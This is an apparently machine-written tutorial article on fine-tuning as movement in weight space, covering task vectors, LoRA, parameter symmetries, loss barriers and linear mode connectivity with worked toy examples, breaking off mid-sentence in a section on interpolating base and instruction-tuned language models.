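# Mode connectivity, loss-landscape geometry and what fine-tuning changes in a neural network

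## Fine-tuning as movement in weight space

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already learned from a large body of data. For example, a company might pretrain a language model on trillions of words, then fine-tune it on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them. This changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In a space with one dimension for every weight, fine-tuning moves the network from one point to another.

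Researchers measure that move by its length, the number of directions it needed, and whether the network would still work at points between two trained solutions. The study of these intermediate points is called mode connectivity. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) traces it to the 2018 discovery that curves of low error connect independently trained networks. Whether any of these measurements predicts how a network behaves is a separate question that requires some background.

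### Weights, loss and the walk downhill

A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, form its weight vector, usually written θ. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba, this vector has 7,615,487,488 entries. Just as two numbers mark a point on a sheet of paper and three mark a point in a room, these entries mark a point in a space of about 7.6 billion dimensions. The arithmetic of distances and directions is the same in this space as in two or three dimensions, even though nobody can picture it.

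The loss is a number for how badly the network does on given examples. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, in units called nats, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Averaging over n examples gives

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta).$$

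When the examples are fixed, the loss L depends only on the weights, and this function is the loss landscape. *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) defines it as an average over a stated distribution of inputs and correct outputs. The same weights can have low loss on Python code and high loss on Portuguese verse, so a claim that a model "stays at low loss" is incomplete without the dataset.

Training is a walk downhill on this landscape. At each step the training program computes the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to every weight, and moves a little way against it:

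$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla L(\theta_k),$$

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. A toy network with two weights makes this concrete. Let the output for an input x be w₂ · ReLU(w₁x), where ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, and let there be a single training example, input 1 with target 2. With squared error and positive weights the loss is (w₁w₂ − 2)². At the point (1, 1) it equals 1 and both slopes are −2, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the network to (1.2, 1.2), where the loss is 0.31. Real training differs in that each step uses only a small batch of examples, which makes the gradient noisy, and in that most optimisers rescale it weight by weight.

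Since nobody can draw the whole landscape, researchers plot slices of it. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) pick a random direction δ and plot L(θ + αδ) as α varies. In their models, which have 93 and 170 million weights, the valley around the current weights is narrow at first and widens early in pretraining. Each slice shows the loss along only one line, and the landscape may look quite different along the line from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned version, which is not a random direction.

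### The weight change

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes full fine-tuning as starting at the pretrained weights Φ₀ and following the gradient on new data to Φ₀ + ΔΦ. The weight change ΔΦ is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before, so it has one entry for each weight in the model. Suppose the toy network finished pretraining at (2, 1), and a new example requires an output of 3 for the same input. The slopes are −2 and −4. One step at a learning rate of 0.05 leads to (2.1, 1.2), which outputs 2.52. The weight change is (0.1, 0.2), and its length is about 0.22.

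Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this difference a "task vector" and added multiples of it to the pretrained weights. A multiple of 0 gives the pretrained model and 1 gives the fine-tuned one. Negative multiples move the pretrained weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a small language model by today's standards, on toxic internet comments, and the share of its outputs that a classifier rated toxic rose from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model, scaled by a factor chosen on held-out data, reduced the share to 0.8%. Adding a random vector of the same magnitude left the share at 4.8% and did not change the model's fit to ordinary text. So one cannot predict the effect of a weight change well from its length alone.

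Developers produce weight changes by several kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce example outputs, usually written by people or by another model. The loss is the next-token loss from above, summed over the tokens of the example answer y to a prompt x:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{data}}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big],$$

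where π_θ is the probability that the model with weights θ assigns. In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes the answers itself and a reward R(y) scores them. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, set the common policy-gradient form of RL beside SFT. There the uphill direction on the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, R(y)\Big].$$

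Both methods use the gradient of a log-probability. They differ in where y comes from and in the factor R(y). In RL, the current model generates y, so the answers change as the model changes, and R(y) sets how strongly each answer affects the weights. Say the model tries a maths problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Many implementations subtract the group's mean reward, here 0.25, so the correct attempt's gradient is multiplied by 0.75 and each wrong attempt's by −0.25, which reverses its direction. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, contrasts per-token imitation with scoring whole responses, which also shows the model what to avoid. The reward can come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check such as a comparison with the known answer.

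Continued pretraining trains the model on a large new body of text with the original next-token objective. Its formula is nearly the same as that of SFT, but the two differ in the amount and kind of data. Developers often use these methods in sequence. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) notes, citing the model's technical report, that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B started from the general Qwen2.5-7B base model and went through continued pretraining on a code-heavy corpus, then SFT. The weight change between the base and the released coder model is the sum of the changes from both stages.

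### LoRA

Full fine-tuning lets every weight move. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the method that Hu and colleagues proposed, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each adapted layer. A layer's weights form a matrix W with d rows and k columns. In the notation of Morris and colleagues, the adapted layer is

$$W' = W + AB,$$

where A has d rows and r columns, B has r rows and k columns, and only A and B receive training. (Hu and colleagues swap the two letters, and many implementations multiply the product by a constant.) The number r caps the rank of the weight change, which is the number of independent rows it contains. At rank 1, A is a single column and B a single row: the column (1, 2) times the row (3, 4) gives a matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), the second just twice the first.

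In a model with several billion weights, a typical matrix size is 4096 by 4096. Full fine-tuning of one such matrix trains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA at rank 1 trains 4096 + 4096 = 8,192, which is 2,048 times fewer, and at rank 16 it trains 131,072. Across all the weight matrices of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, rank-1 LoRA trains about 3 million numbers, according to *LoRA Without Regret* from the AI company Thinking Machines.

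Hu and colleagues start the left-hand factor at zero, so the product is also zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained weights. A rank-1 product has only 8,192 trained numbers, but it generally changes all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, though it cannot change them independently. LoRA therefore restricts which changes to the weights are possible, but does not by itself keep those changes small.

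### Different weights, the same function

A weight vector determines a function, but the reverse fails: many weight vectors compute exactly the same function. Consider a network with one hidden layer, f(x) = W₂σ(W₁x), in which σ applies the same simple function to each hidden neuron separately. Swap two hidden neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing connections, and nothing changes in the output, because the final sum does not depend on the order of its terms. In matrix form, with P a matrix that reorders the neurons,

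$$W_2P^{\top}\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

The middle step holds because reordering the neurons and then applying σ gives the same result as applying σ and then reordering, a point that *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) identifies as the key to the derivation. A layer with h hidden neurons therefore has h! equivalent orderings. For h = 8,960, the hidden width of the layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B, h! has more than 31,000 digits.

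Rescaling is the other classic case. ReLU satisfies ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z) for any positive c, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the function unchanged. In the toy network, the weights (2, 1), (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4) all output exactly 2. Reordering works for any σ, but free rescaling fails for functions that flatten out, such as the sigmoid or tanh, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes. Transformers, the architecture of current language models, also have symmetries. Reordering the heads of an attention layer (the part that moves information between tokens) leaves the function unchanged. In standard attention, an invertible matrix applied to the query weights also cancels against a matching one applied to the key weights.

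Zhao and colleagues distinguish rescaling from reordering by their effect on the shape of the landscape. Rescaling is continuous, so it stretches a single solution into a curve or surface of equally good ones, while reordering is discrete and produces separate copies of the same solution at different points in weight space.

Wang measured how badly this can mislead someone who compares weights directly. He randomly shuffled the 8,960 hidden neurons in one block of the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model and confirmed that the block's output changed by no more than 0.00001, which is rounding error. The shuffle reduced the cosine similarity between these weights and those of the instruction-tuned version (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) from about 1.000 to about 0.002. Rescaling had a smaller effect. Wang multiplied the channels of a normalisation layer by random factors between 0.5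 and 2 and reversed the scaling in the weights that follow it, which raised the measured relative distance between the two versions' attention weights from 0.0037 to 0.0856.

The distance between the weight vectors of two networks trained from separate random starts means almost nothing unless someone first matches up their neurons. In fine-tuning, distance from the pretrained weights is meaningful because the network starts with its neurons in a given order, and the similarity of about 1.000 in Wang's comparison indicates that instruction tuning kept that order. Rescaling can still distort this distance.

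### Three questions that are easy to confuse

How far the weights moved, how the loss looks along the way, and how the model's outputs changed are separate questions. Writing on fine-tuning often treats an answer to one as an answer to another, for instance by concluding that the model hardly changed because the weights hardly moved. In the examples above, Wang's shuffled block moved a long way in weight space but its outputs stayed the same, and of two vectors with equal magnitude, one greatly changed GPT-2's toxicity while the other had no effect on it.

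The loss along the path is also independent of the other two. In the toy network, the weights (4, 0.5) and (0.5, 4) compute the same function, and both have zero loss on the original example. Their average, (2.25, 2.25), outputs 5.06 where the target is 2, for a loss of 9.4. The straight line between the two solutions therefore crosses a region of high loss, called a barrier, even though the curve w₁w₂ = 2 connects them with zero loss throughout.

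Models fine-tuned to the same task accuracy can differ in how their weights changed. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) used both methods to train RoBERTa-base, an older encoder-only language model (built to represent text, not to write it), to equivalent accuracy on six text-classification tasks. The weight changes from the two methods had visibly different structure, and the fully fine-tuned models lost more of their original language-modelling ability.

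Each of the common measures needs particular inputs, and those inputs limit which of the questions it can address.

| Measure | What it needs | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and cosine similarity | Weights before and after | How far the weights moved |
| Update sparsity (share of weights left identical) and rank | Weights before and after | The form of the move |
| Intrinsic dimension (fewest trainable coordinates that suffice) | Many training runs and a performance target | How much freedom of movement the task requires |
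| Barrier on the straight line between two solutions | Two sets of weights and a dataset | The loss along the way |
| Sharpness (how steeply the loss curves upward) | One set of weights and a dataset | The loss close by |
| Stable region (where benchmark scores barely change) | One model, many altered copies and benchmarks | How far the weights can move before scores fall |
| KL divergence | Both models' output probabilities on chosen inputs | How the outputs changed |
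| Diagnostic set (examples on which a shortcut gives wrong answers) | A model's answers | Which rule the model relies on |

KL divergence measures how much two models' output probabilities differ. Suppose the base model gives two next words a probability of 0.5 each, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence of the fine-tuned model from the base is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. It would be zero if the two models agreed. The calculation uses only output probabilities, so reordering or rescaling neurons in ways that leave the outputs unchanged does not affect it. *RL's Razor* (2025) reports that this divergence, measured on the new task, predicts how much of its earlier ability a model loses under both SFT and RL. The divergence depends on the inputs, so two models can agree almost perfectly on one set of prompts and differ widely on another.

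## Linear mode connectivity: definition, measurement and cause

The toy network has a barrier on the straight line and a zero-loss curve around it, and full-sized networks have a similar geometry. In 2018 two groups, working separately, found curves of low loss between independently trained networks. Researchers already knew that the loss is high on the straight line between such networks, which had suggested that good solutions were isolated from one another.

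### Curved paths

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained the curve itself. They took two networks with weights w₁ and w₂, trained from different random starts, and held them fixed as the ends of a curve with one adjustable control point θ:

$$\phi_\theta(t) = (1-t)^2 w_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta + t^2 w_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

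Training the control point θ, which is a full set of weights, bends the path around the barrier. At each step, the program picks a random t, builds the network at that point on the curve, computes its loss on a batch of training data, and changes θ slightly to reduce that loss.

They tested this on VGG-16, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The two endpoints had test errors of about 7%. The error reached 90%, the rate for random guessing, on the straight line, but never exceeded 7.01% on the trained curve, which was 1.55 times as long. For a small recurrent language model, test perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss) was about 79 at the endpoints and peaked at 616 on the line and 84 on the curve.

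Rescaling neurons also produces curves of constant loss, but every network on such a curve computes the same function. To test whether this was also true of these paths, Garipov and colleagues averaged the predictions of one endpoint with those of other networks along the curve. For a 164-layer residual network, averaging with a network at t = 0.4 or beyond, where t is the position along the curve, gave as few errors as averaging the two independently trained endpoints. Averaging networks that compute the same function would not have reduced the error, so the curve must pass through networks that compute different functions.

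Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, started instead from a chain of points along the straight line between the two solutions. They moved each point to reduce its loss, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points could not fall back into the solutions. They added more points wherever the loss between neighbours was still too high. For ResNet-20, a small residual network, the training loss on CIFAR-10 was 0.016 at the solutions and peaked at 0.032 on the path, against 2.3 for an untrained network. Smaller networks had higher remaining barriers. The path raised test error by 2.2 percentage points for a network with a single convolutional layer of 12 channels, compared with 0.5 for ResNet-20.

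They attribute the effect of size to spare capacity and illustrate this with a network that computes XOR (output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1) using two hidden neurons, A and B. Exchanging the two neurons gives an equivalent network, but every path between the two versions includes a network that misclassifies at least one input. Adding a third neuron makes an error-free path possible. The spare neuron first copies B's role, and the output layer stops using B. B can then change into a copy of A without affecting the output, after which A takes over the spare neuron's role. Finally the spare neuron switches off, and A and B have exchanged roles with no error at any stage.

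Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, found multi-dimensional regions of low loss that connect many independently trained models. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built low-loss paths for an image-generating diffusion model and for a model that matches images to captions. They also note that the early search methods failed on some pairs, so the claim that low-loss paths connect "almost any two solutions" is an empirical generalisation that depends on how good the search is.

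Finding a low-loss curved path between two networks is weak evidence about that particular pair, because the search can adjust as many numbers as the network has weights. Only one straight line connects two sets of weights, so measuring the loss along it requires no search. The straight line also matters for averaging two models, since every weighted average of their weights lies on it.

### The barrier and how to measure it

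Let θ_A and θ_B be two sets of weights and L the loss on a stated dataset. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the linear path exceeds the weighted average of the endpoint losses:

$$B(\theta_A,\theta_B) = \max_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big[L\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B\big) - \lambda L(\theta_A) - (1-\lambda)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

The bracket is zero at λ = 0 and λ = 1, so the barrier is never negative. Two trained solutions are linearly mode connected if they have similar losses and the barrier between them is about zero. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) both use this formula.

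To measure it, one picks evenly spaced values of λ, averages the two weight vectors at each value, and evaluates the resulting network on the dataset. This requires no training, only one evaluation per point. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) used 30 points, and Garipov and colleagues used 121. Networks with batch normalisation need an extra step because they store the mean and spread of each layer's outputs during training, and an averaged network has no stored values of its own. Garipov and colleagues therefore ran the training data through each network on the path once more to compute them.

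One reason published barriers are often not comparable is that they are measured from different reference levels. Frankle and colleagues subtract the plain mean of the two endpoint errors from the highest error on the path, whereas Garipov and colleagues, in one case, compare the highest loss on a path with the larger of the two endpoint losses. Suppose the endpoint losses are 1.0 and 2.0, and the loss climbs steadily from one to the other, passing 1.8 at the midpoint, where it is furthest above the weighted average. The formula above gives a barrier of 0.3. Subtracting the plain mean gives 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5, and using the larger endpoint as the reference gives zero. The three measures agree when the endpoint losses are equal, as is usual for two runs of the same recipe but not for a base model and its fine-tuned version.

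Whether two networks count as connected can also depend on whether loss or accuracy is measured. Garipov and colleagues trained two simple fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On the line between them, the training loss rose about 36-fold, from 0.018 to 0.657, but test error rose only from about 1.5% to 3.18%. Frankle and colleagues treat an increase in error of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier, so the MNIST pair counts as connected on the test set. On the training set, error rose from 0.01% to 2.13%, slightly more than that rule allows.

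The barriers in accuracy and loss can differ far more than this. In an n-layer ReLU network without batch normalisation, multiplying every layer's weights by a positive number t (and the biases by matching powers of t) multiplies the output scores by tⁿ. This does not change the ranking of the classes, so the accuracy stays the same however small t becomes. But as t shrinks, the predicted probabilities approach a uniform guess and the loss rises. Garipov and colleagues point out that one can join any two such networks by shrinking one almost to zero and growing the other back, which gives a path with no barrier in accuracy and a large one in loss.

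### A barrier from symmetry alone

The earlier toy network had a barrier between two sets of weights that compute the same function. An even simpler model shows how the height of such a barrier depends on the distance between the solutions. Let the output be abx, where a and b are weights, and let the loss be (ab − 1)², so every point with ab = 1 has zero loss.

The points (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both perfect. Their midpoint is (1.25, 1.25), where the product is 1.5625 and the loss is 0.316. The points (1.25, 0.8) and (1, 1) are also perfect, and their midpoint (1.125, 0.9) has a product of 1.0125 and a loss of only 0.00016. For any two solutions (a, 1/a) and (c, 1/c) with a and c positive, multiplying out the weighted average gives

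$$L(\lambda) = \left[\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\frac{(a-c)^2}{ac}\right]^2.$$

The highest loss is at the midpoint, and for nearby solutions it grows with the fourth power of a − c. The first pair is 6.6 times as far apart as the second, and its barrier is 2,025 times as high. Both barriers exist even though the endpoints in each pair behave identically. Multiplying a by 4 and dividing b by 4 turns (0.5, 2) into (2, 0.5), and the barrier disappears because the two points now coincide.

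The toy model also shows that linear connectivity is not transitive. The barriers between (2, 0.5) and (1, 1) and between (1, 1) and (0.5, 2) are both 0.016. With a tolerance of 0.02, the middle solution is therefore connected to both outer ones, but the outer ones are not connected to each other. Calling a set of solutions a basin thus requires checking every pair, not just neighbours in a chain. The example also shows why one bend in a path helps so much, since a detour through (1, 1) lowers the peak loss between the outer solutions from 0.316 to 0.016.

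In this model, no low-loss path connects the perfect solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because every path between them passes through a = 0, where the loss is 1. This obstacle comes from having only one hidden neuron. For linear networks with at least two hidden neurons and invertible weight matrices, *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that a zero-loss path, which may be curved, connects any two perfect solutions once the neurons are suitably reordered.

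### When two runs end up connected

Frankle and colleagues asked how long two runs must share the same training for their endpoints to be linearly connected. They trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained each to completion with its own data order and random alterations of the training images. Then they measured the barrier in error between the finished copies.

With k = 0 the copies share only their random initial weights. For LeNet, a small network for MNIST, the error on the path between the trained copies rose by less than one percentage point. For every larger network it rose to the level of random guessing, so starting from identical weights was not enough to put two runs of these networks in the same basin.

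However, a short period of shared training was enough. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 became stable (which they define as a barrier below 2 percentage points) after 2,000 steps, or 3% of training, and VGG-16 after 1,000 steps. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, ResNet-50 became stable in test error after 20% of training and Inception-v3 after 16%. In training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any k they tried. This difference is another reason to state which dataset the error was measured on.

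Copies that separate later also have less time to diverge, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this on the two CIFAR-10 networks by giving the copies a full-length training run after separation for every value of k, with the learning rate reset to its initial value. The barriers were indistinguishable from before, so the result depended on the state of the network when the copies separated.

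Fine-tuning two copies of one pretrained model resembles this experiment with a very late split, except that the training data also change at the split. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared ResNet-50 networks fine-tuned from ImageNet-pretrained weights with networks trained from random weights. They trained both kinds on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, and on photographs, clip art and quick drawings from the DomainNet collection.

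The linear path between two fine-tuned networks generally had no barrier, and some points in the middle did slightly better than either end. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when both runs started from the same random weights. On CheXpert, where long training led to overfitting, there was even a small barrier between the best and final checkpoints of a single from-scratch run, but not between those of a fine-tuning run.

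An obvious guess is that fine-tuned networks are connected because they are close together. Neyshabur and colleagues report the following distances (their caption calls them feature distances, but their text describes distances between weights):

| Target data | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks trained from scratch | Fine-tuned to pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 200 | 255 | 237 |
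| DomainNet clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| DomainNet quick drawings | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| DomainNet photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |

The guess looks plausible for the DomainNet tasks, where the from-scratch pairs are about four times as far apart as the fine-tuned pairs. But on CheXpert, the from-scratch pair is only 28% further apart than the fine-tuned pair (255 against 200), and only the fine-tuned pair is connected, so distance alone doesn't explain which pairs are connected.

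The distances in the table also suggest that different runs on the same data move partly in the same direction. If two clip-art networks each lie 157 from the pretrained weights and had moved at right angles to each other, they would be about 222 apart. They are actually 178 apart, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of roughly 0.36 between the two weight changes. The same calculation for CheXpert gives 0.64.

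Neyshabur and colleagues define a basin as a convex region where the loss stays near its average and beyond which it rises. To find the edge, they extended the line between two solutions past each endpoint. Pairs of networks fine-tuned on DomainNet photographs lie in a region where test error averages 21.1% and typically stays within 0.4 percentage points of that average. Pairs trained from scratch share no such region at any reasonable tolerance.

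### Why a small change can leave no barrier

The simplest explanation for the missing barrier needs two assumptions. The first is that, between the two fine-tuned models, the outputs change almost linearly with the weights. Write f(θ, x) for the network's output scores on input x, before their conversion to probabilities. If the weight changes are small enough, then

$$f(\theta_0+\Delta, x) \approx f(\theta_0,x) + J(x)\,\Delta,$$

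where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, Δ a weight change, and J(x) the matrix of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. Applying this to the two weight changes and to their weighted average gives

$$f\big(\lambda\theta_A+(1-\lambda)\theta_B,x\big) \approx \lambda f(\theta_A,x)+(1-\lambda)f(\theta_B,x).$$

So averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the output scores.

The second assumption is that the loss ℓ is convex in the output scores, meaning that its value at an average of two score vectors is never above the average of its values at each. This is true of squared error and of the usual cross-entropy loss. It follows that

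$$\ell\big(\lambda f_A+(1-\lambda)f_B\big) \le \lambda\,\ell(f_A)+(1-\lambda)\,\ell(f_B)$$

on every example, and hence on average over the dataset. The right-hand side is the reference level in the barrier formula, so no barrier can arise.

Suppose there are two classes, and model A scores the correct one 1 higher than the other, while model B scores it 3 higher. Their losses are 0.313 and 0.049, which average 0.181. The midpoint model scores the correct class 2 higher, for a loss of 0.127. This is 0.054 below the average of the endpoint losses, a difference called the convexity gap, and it fits the observation that points in the middle of a path sometimes do better than the ends. The argument does not apply directly to accuracy, which is not convex, but a weaker result holds. If both endpoints give the correct class the highest score, so does every average of them.

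Real networks are only approximately linear, but a small departure from linearity allows only a small barrier. If each output score on the path differs from the linear prediction by at most ε, cross-entropy changes by at most 2ε, so the barrier is at most 2ε. A barrier of 0.5 nats therefore requires some score to depart from linearity by at least 0.25. In the toy model, the departure at the midpoint is −(a₁ − a₂)(b₁ − b₂)/4, which is 0.5625 for the distant pair and 0.0125 for the close pair. Because both endpoints have zero loss, squaring these departures gives the midpoint losses of 0.316 and 0.00016. Scaling both differences by the same factor multiplies the departure by the square of that factor. The departure also depends on direction. If only a differs between two points, the output is linear along the path no matter how far apart they are.

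That would be consistent with the CheXpert result, where two pairs at similar distances had different paths. Other evidence from the same experiment fits the linear picture less well. When wide networks are nearly linear in their weight changes, their internal features hardly change during training. Neyshabur and colleagues compared the features of a network fine-tuned on CheXpert with those of the pretrained one, on a scale where 1 means identical up to rotation and scaling. The similarity was 0.62 at the first layer and only 0.05 in the last block. Because fine-tuning changed the features this much, near-linearity around the pretrained weights is probably not the full reason the fine-tuned networks are connected.

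The absence of a barrier also does not prove that the outputs are linear. In the toy model, the points (0, 0) and (2, 1) both have a loss of 1. The output grows quadratically along the line between them, but the loss never rises above 1. This shows that the two assumptions, though sufficient for connectivity, are not necessary.

### Removing barriers by alignment

Networks trained from separate random starts do not share an ordering of neurons the way two fine-tuned copies of one model do, and this mismatch may cause some of the barrier between them. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) restates a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that the mismatch causes the whole barrier in wide enough networks, so that almost any two solutions found by ordinary training become linearly connected after a suitable reordering of one network's neurons.

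This claim has a weak and a strong version. In the weak version, the reordering can be different for every pair of networks. The strong version requires a single reordering of each network that connects it to all the others at once, which is necessary to bring every solution into a common basin. Most experiments report success on pairs, which supports only the weak version.

One way to find a reordering is to match neurons with similar weights. Suppose network A has two hidden neurons with incoming weights (3, 1) and outgoing weights (1, 2), and network B has incoming weights (1, 3) and outgoing weights (2, 1). Multiplying corresponding weights and adding the products gives a similarity score of 10 in the current order and 15 if B's neurons are swapped, so the method swaps them. With thousands of neurons, this is an assignment problem. The method solves it with standard algorithms one layer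 at a time, and repeats the process because each layer's best order depends on the order of its neighbouring layers. Other versions match neurons by their activations on shared data, or search for the ordering that gives the lowest loss on the path between the networks.

*Git Re-Basin* (2022) introduced three such algorithms, which connected large residual networks without a barrier in seconds to minutes. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) notes that these included two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. The algorithms failed on thin networks, which fits the conjecture, since it was about wide networks. *Git Re-Basin* concludes that reordering is necessary to the explanation but not sufficient.

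Theus and colleagues found that barriers between transformers often remained after reordering neurons to match, so they used a larger family of transformations that leave the function unchanged. These can reorder attention heads or divide one head's output between two. They can also apply any rotation to the residual stream, the vector that passes from layer to layer, provided that the adjoining weights are adjusted to compensate. The team first matched weights under these rules, then trained the transformations by gradient descent to reduce the loss of the interpolated network. This produced the first linear paths with low or zero barriers between independently trained vision transformers and between independently trained GPT-2 models.

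How freely a network's weights can be changed without changing its output depends on details of the architecture. In standard attention, a matrix applied to the query weights can be cancelled by a matching matrix applied to the key weights. Many current language models use rotary position encoding, which represents word order by rotating queries and keys through angles that depend on position. That rotation comes between the two matrices and stops most such pairs from cancelling. Tran and colleagues prove that, in general, only matrices built from two-by-two blocks that rotate and rescale still cancel. For a head of width 128, this leaves 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. In their experiments, whether aligned transformers were linearly connected depended crucially on the position encoding.

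*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) reports the largest-scale results so far. Earlier methods transformed one model to match a fixed second model, whereas Li and Shen trained transformations of both. They report near-zero barriers on WikiText, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, for language models with 160 million weights. Language models with billions of weights had small barriers, and a large vision transformer kept more than 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the entire path.

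These trained alignments call for some of the same caution as curved paths, because gradient descent chooses the transformations to lower the loss on the path, even though the path is straight and the endpoints keep their functions. The results show that two independently trained transformers have equivalent forms joined by a straight path on which the loss stays low. They do not show that the original weights can be averaged, since the barrier between the unaligned models remains.

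If symmetry causes the barrier, then removing the symmetry from the architecture should remove the barrier without any alignment. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) examines designs of this kind. In one, a random subset of each neuron's weights stays fixed at constant values, so that no two neurons in a layer are interchangeable. Only some of these designs produce linear connectivity between independent runs, and Bürgin and colleagues trace the failures to the data. A neuron that receives no usable input from a certain pixel can often reconstruct it from correlated pixels nearby, so it can still take over another neuron's role on every image that the network actually receives. In their analysis, the deciding factor is how large a neuron's weights would have to be to take over that role. When they would have to be much larger, training tends to give each neuron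 the same role in every run, and the networks can then be linearly connected without alignment.

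## Linear paths between fine-tuned language models

The vision results suggest that two language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights should have no barrier between them. This has mostly held for supervised fine-tuning, although BERT models fine-tuned on the same task can fall into separate clusters. The evidence is more mixed for very long further training, reinforcement learning and LoRA, and some of the reported barriers depend on how experimenters measured them.

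### Early evidence from small models

In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of copies of T5-base, an older text-to-text model, and varied one training setting per experiment. They then scored 24 evenly spaced weighted averages of the two copies' parameters. One of the two main tasks was MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

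With full fine-tuning, performance held up along the line between copies that saw the data in different orders. It generally also held up when each copy started from the pretrained weights plus different random noise. With adapters, which are small trainable modules inserted into a frozen model, performance dropped only slightly when the data order differed but fell significantly when the adapters started from different random weights. A trained curve of the kind Garipov and colleagues used avoided most of the larger drop.

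The adapters had only 2.38% as many trainable weights as the full model, and Qin and colleagues suggest that more trainable weights improve connectivity. The starting points could also explain the difference. Adding noise to pretrained weights largely preserves the order of the neurons, but two randomly initialised adapters, much like two networks trained from scratch, have no common order, even when they are added to copies of the same pretrained model.

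Pairs of fine-tuned models stayed connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps. Longer training sometimes made the connection worse for adapters, and it also worsened when one copy trained for longer than the other.

Two copies trained on separate halves of MNLI were also well connected, so the copies did not need to share training examples. When one copy was trained on MNLI and the other on ANLI, a second dataset for the same task, the score on each dataset rose or fell almost steadily along the line, with no dip in the middle. Moving from the MNLI model towards the ANLI model, the averaged models first began to misclassify the MNLI training examples that had been hard to learn, and later the easy ones. Models fine-tuned on two different tasks, MNLI and the sentiment dataset SST-2, each scored close to chance on the other's task.

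To measure the effect of pretraining, Qin and colleagues pretrained RoBERTa-base from scratch and fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on MNLI. The drop between fully fine-tuned copies disappeared for checkpoints with more than 6,250 pretraining steps, about 5% of the computation used for BERT. Longer pretraining also led to more good models on the line between the MNLI and SST-2 models, and by 60,000 steps no part of that line was poor at both tasks.

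These models are small by today's standards. Qin and colleagues also set no numerical threshold for a "significant" drop. Their finding that more pretraining helps has since reappeared in much larger models.

### From a base model to its instruction-tuned version

Qin and colleagues mostly joined two fine-tuned models. Wang instead measured the loss between a base model and its own further-trained version, using public models with 1 to 8 billion weights. He averaged the weights of each transformer block (one layer's attention and feed-forward weights) as

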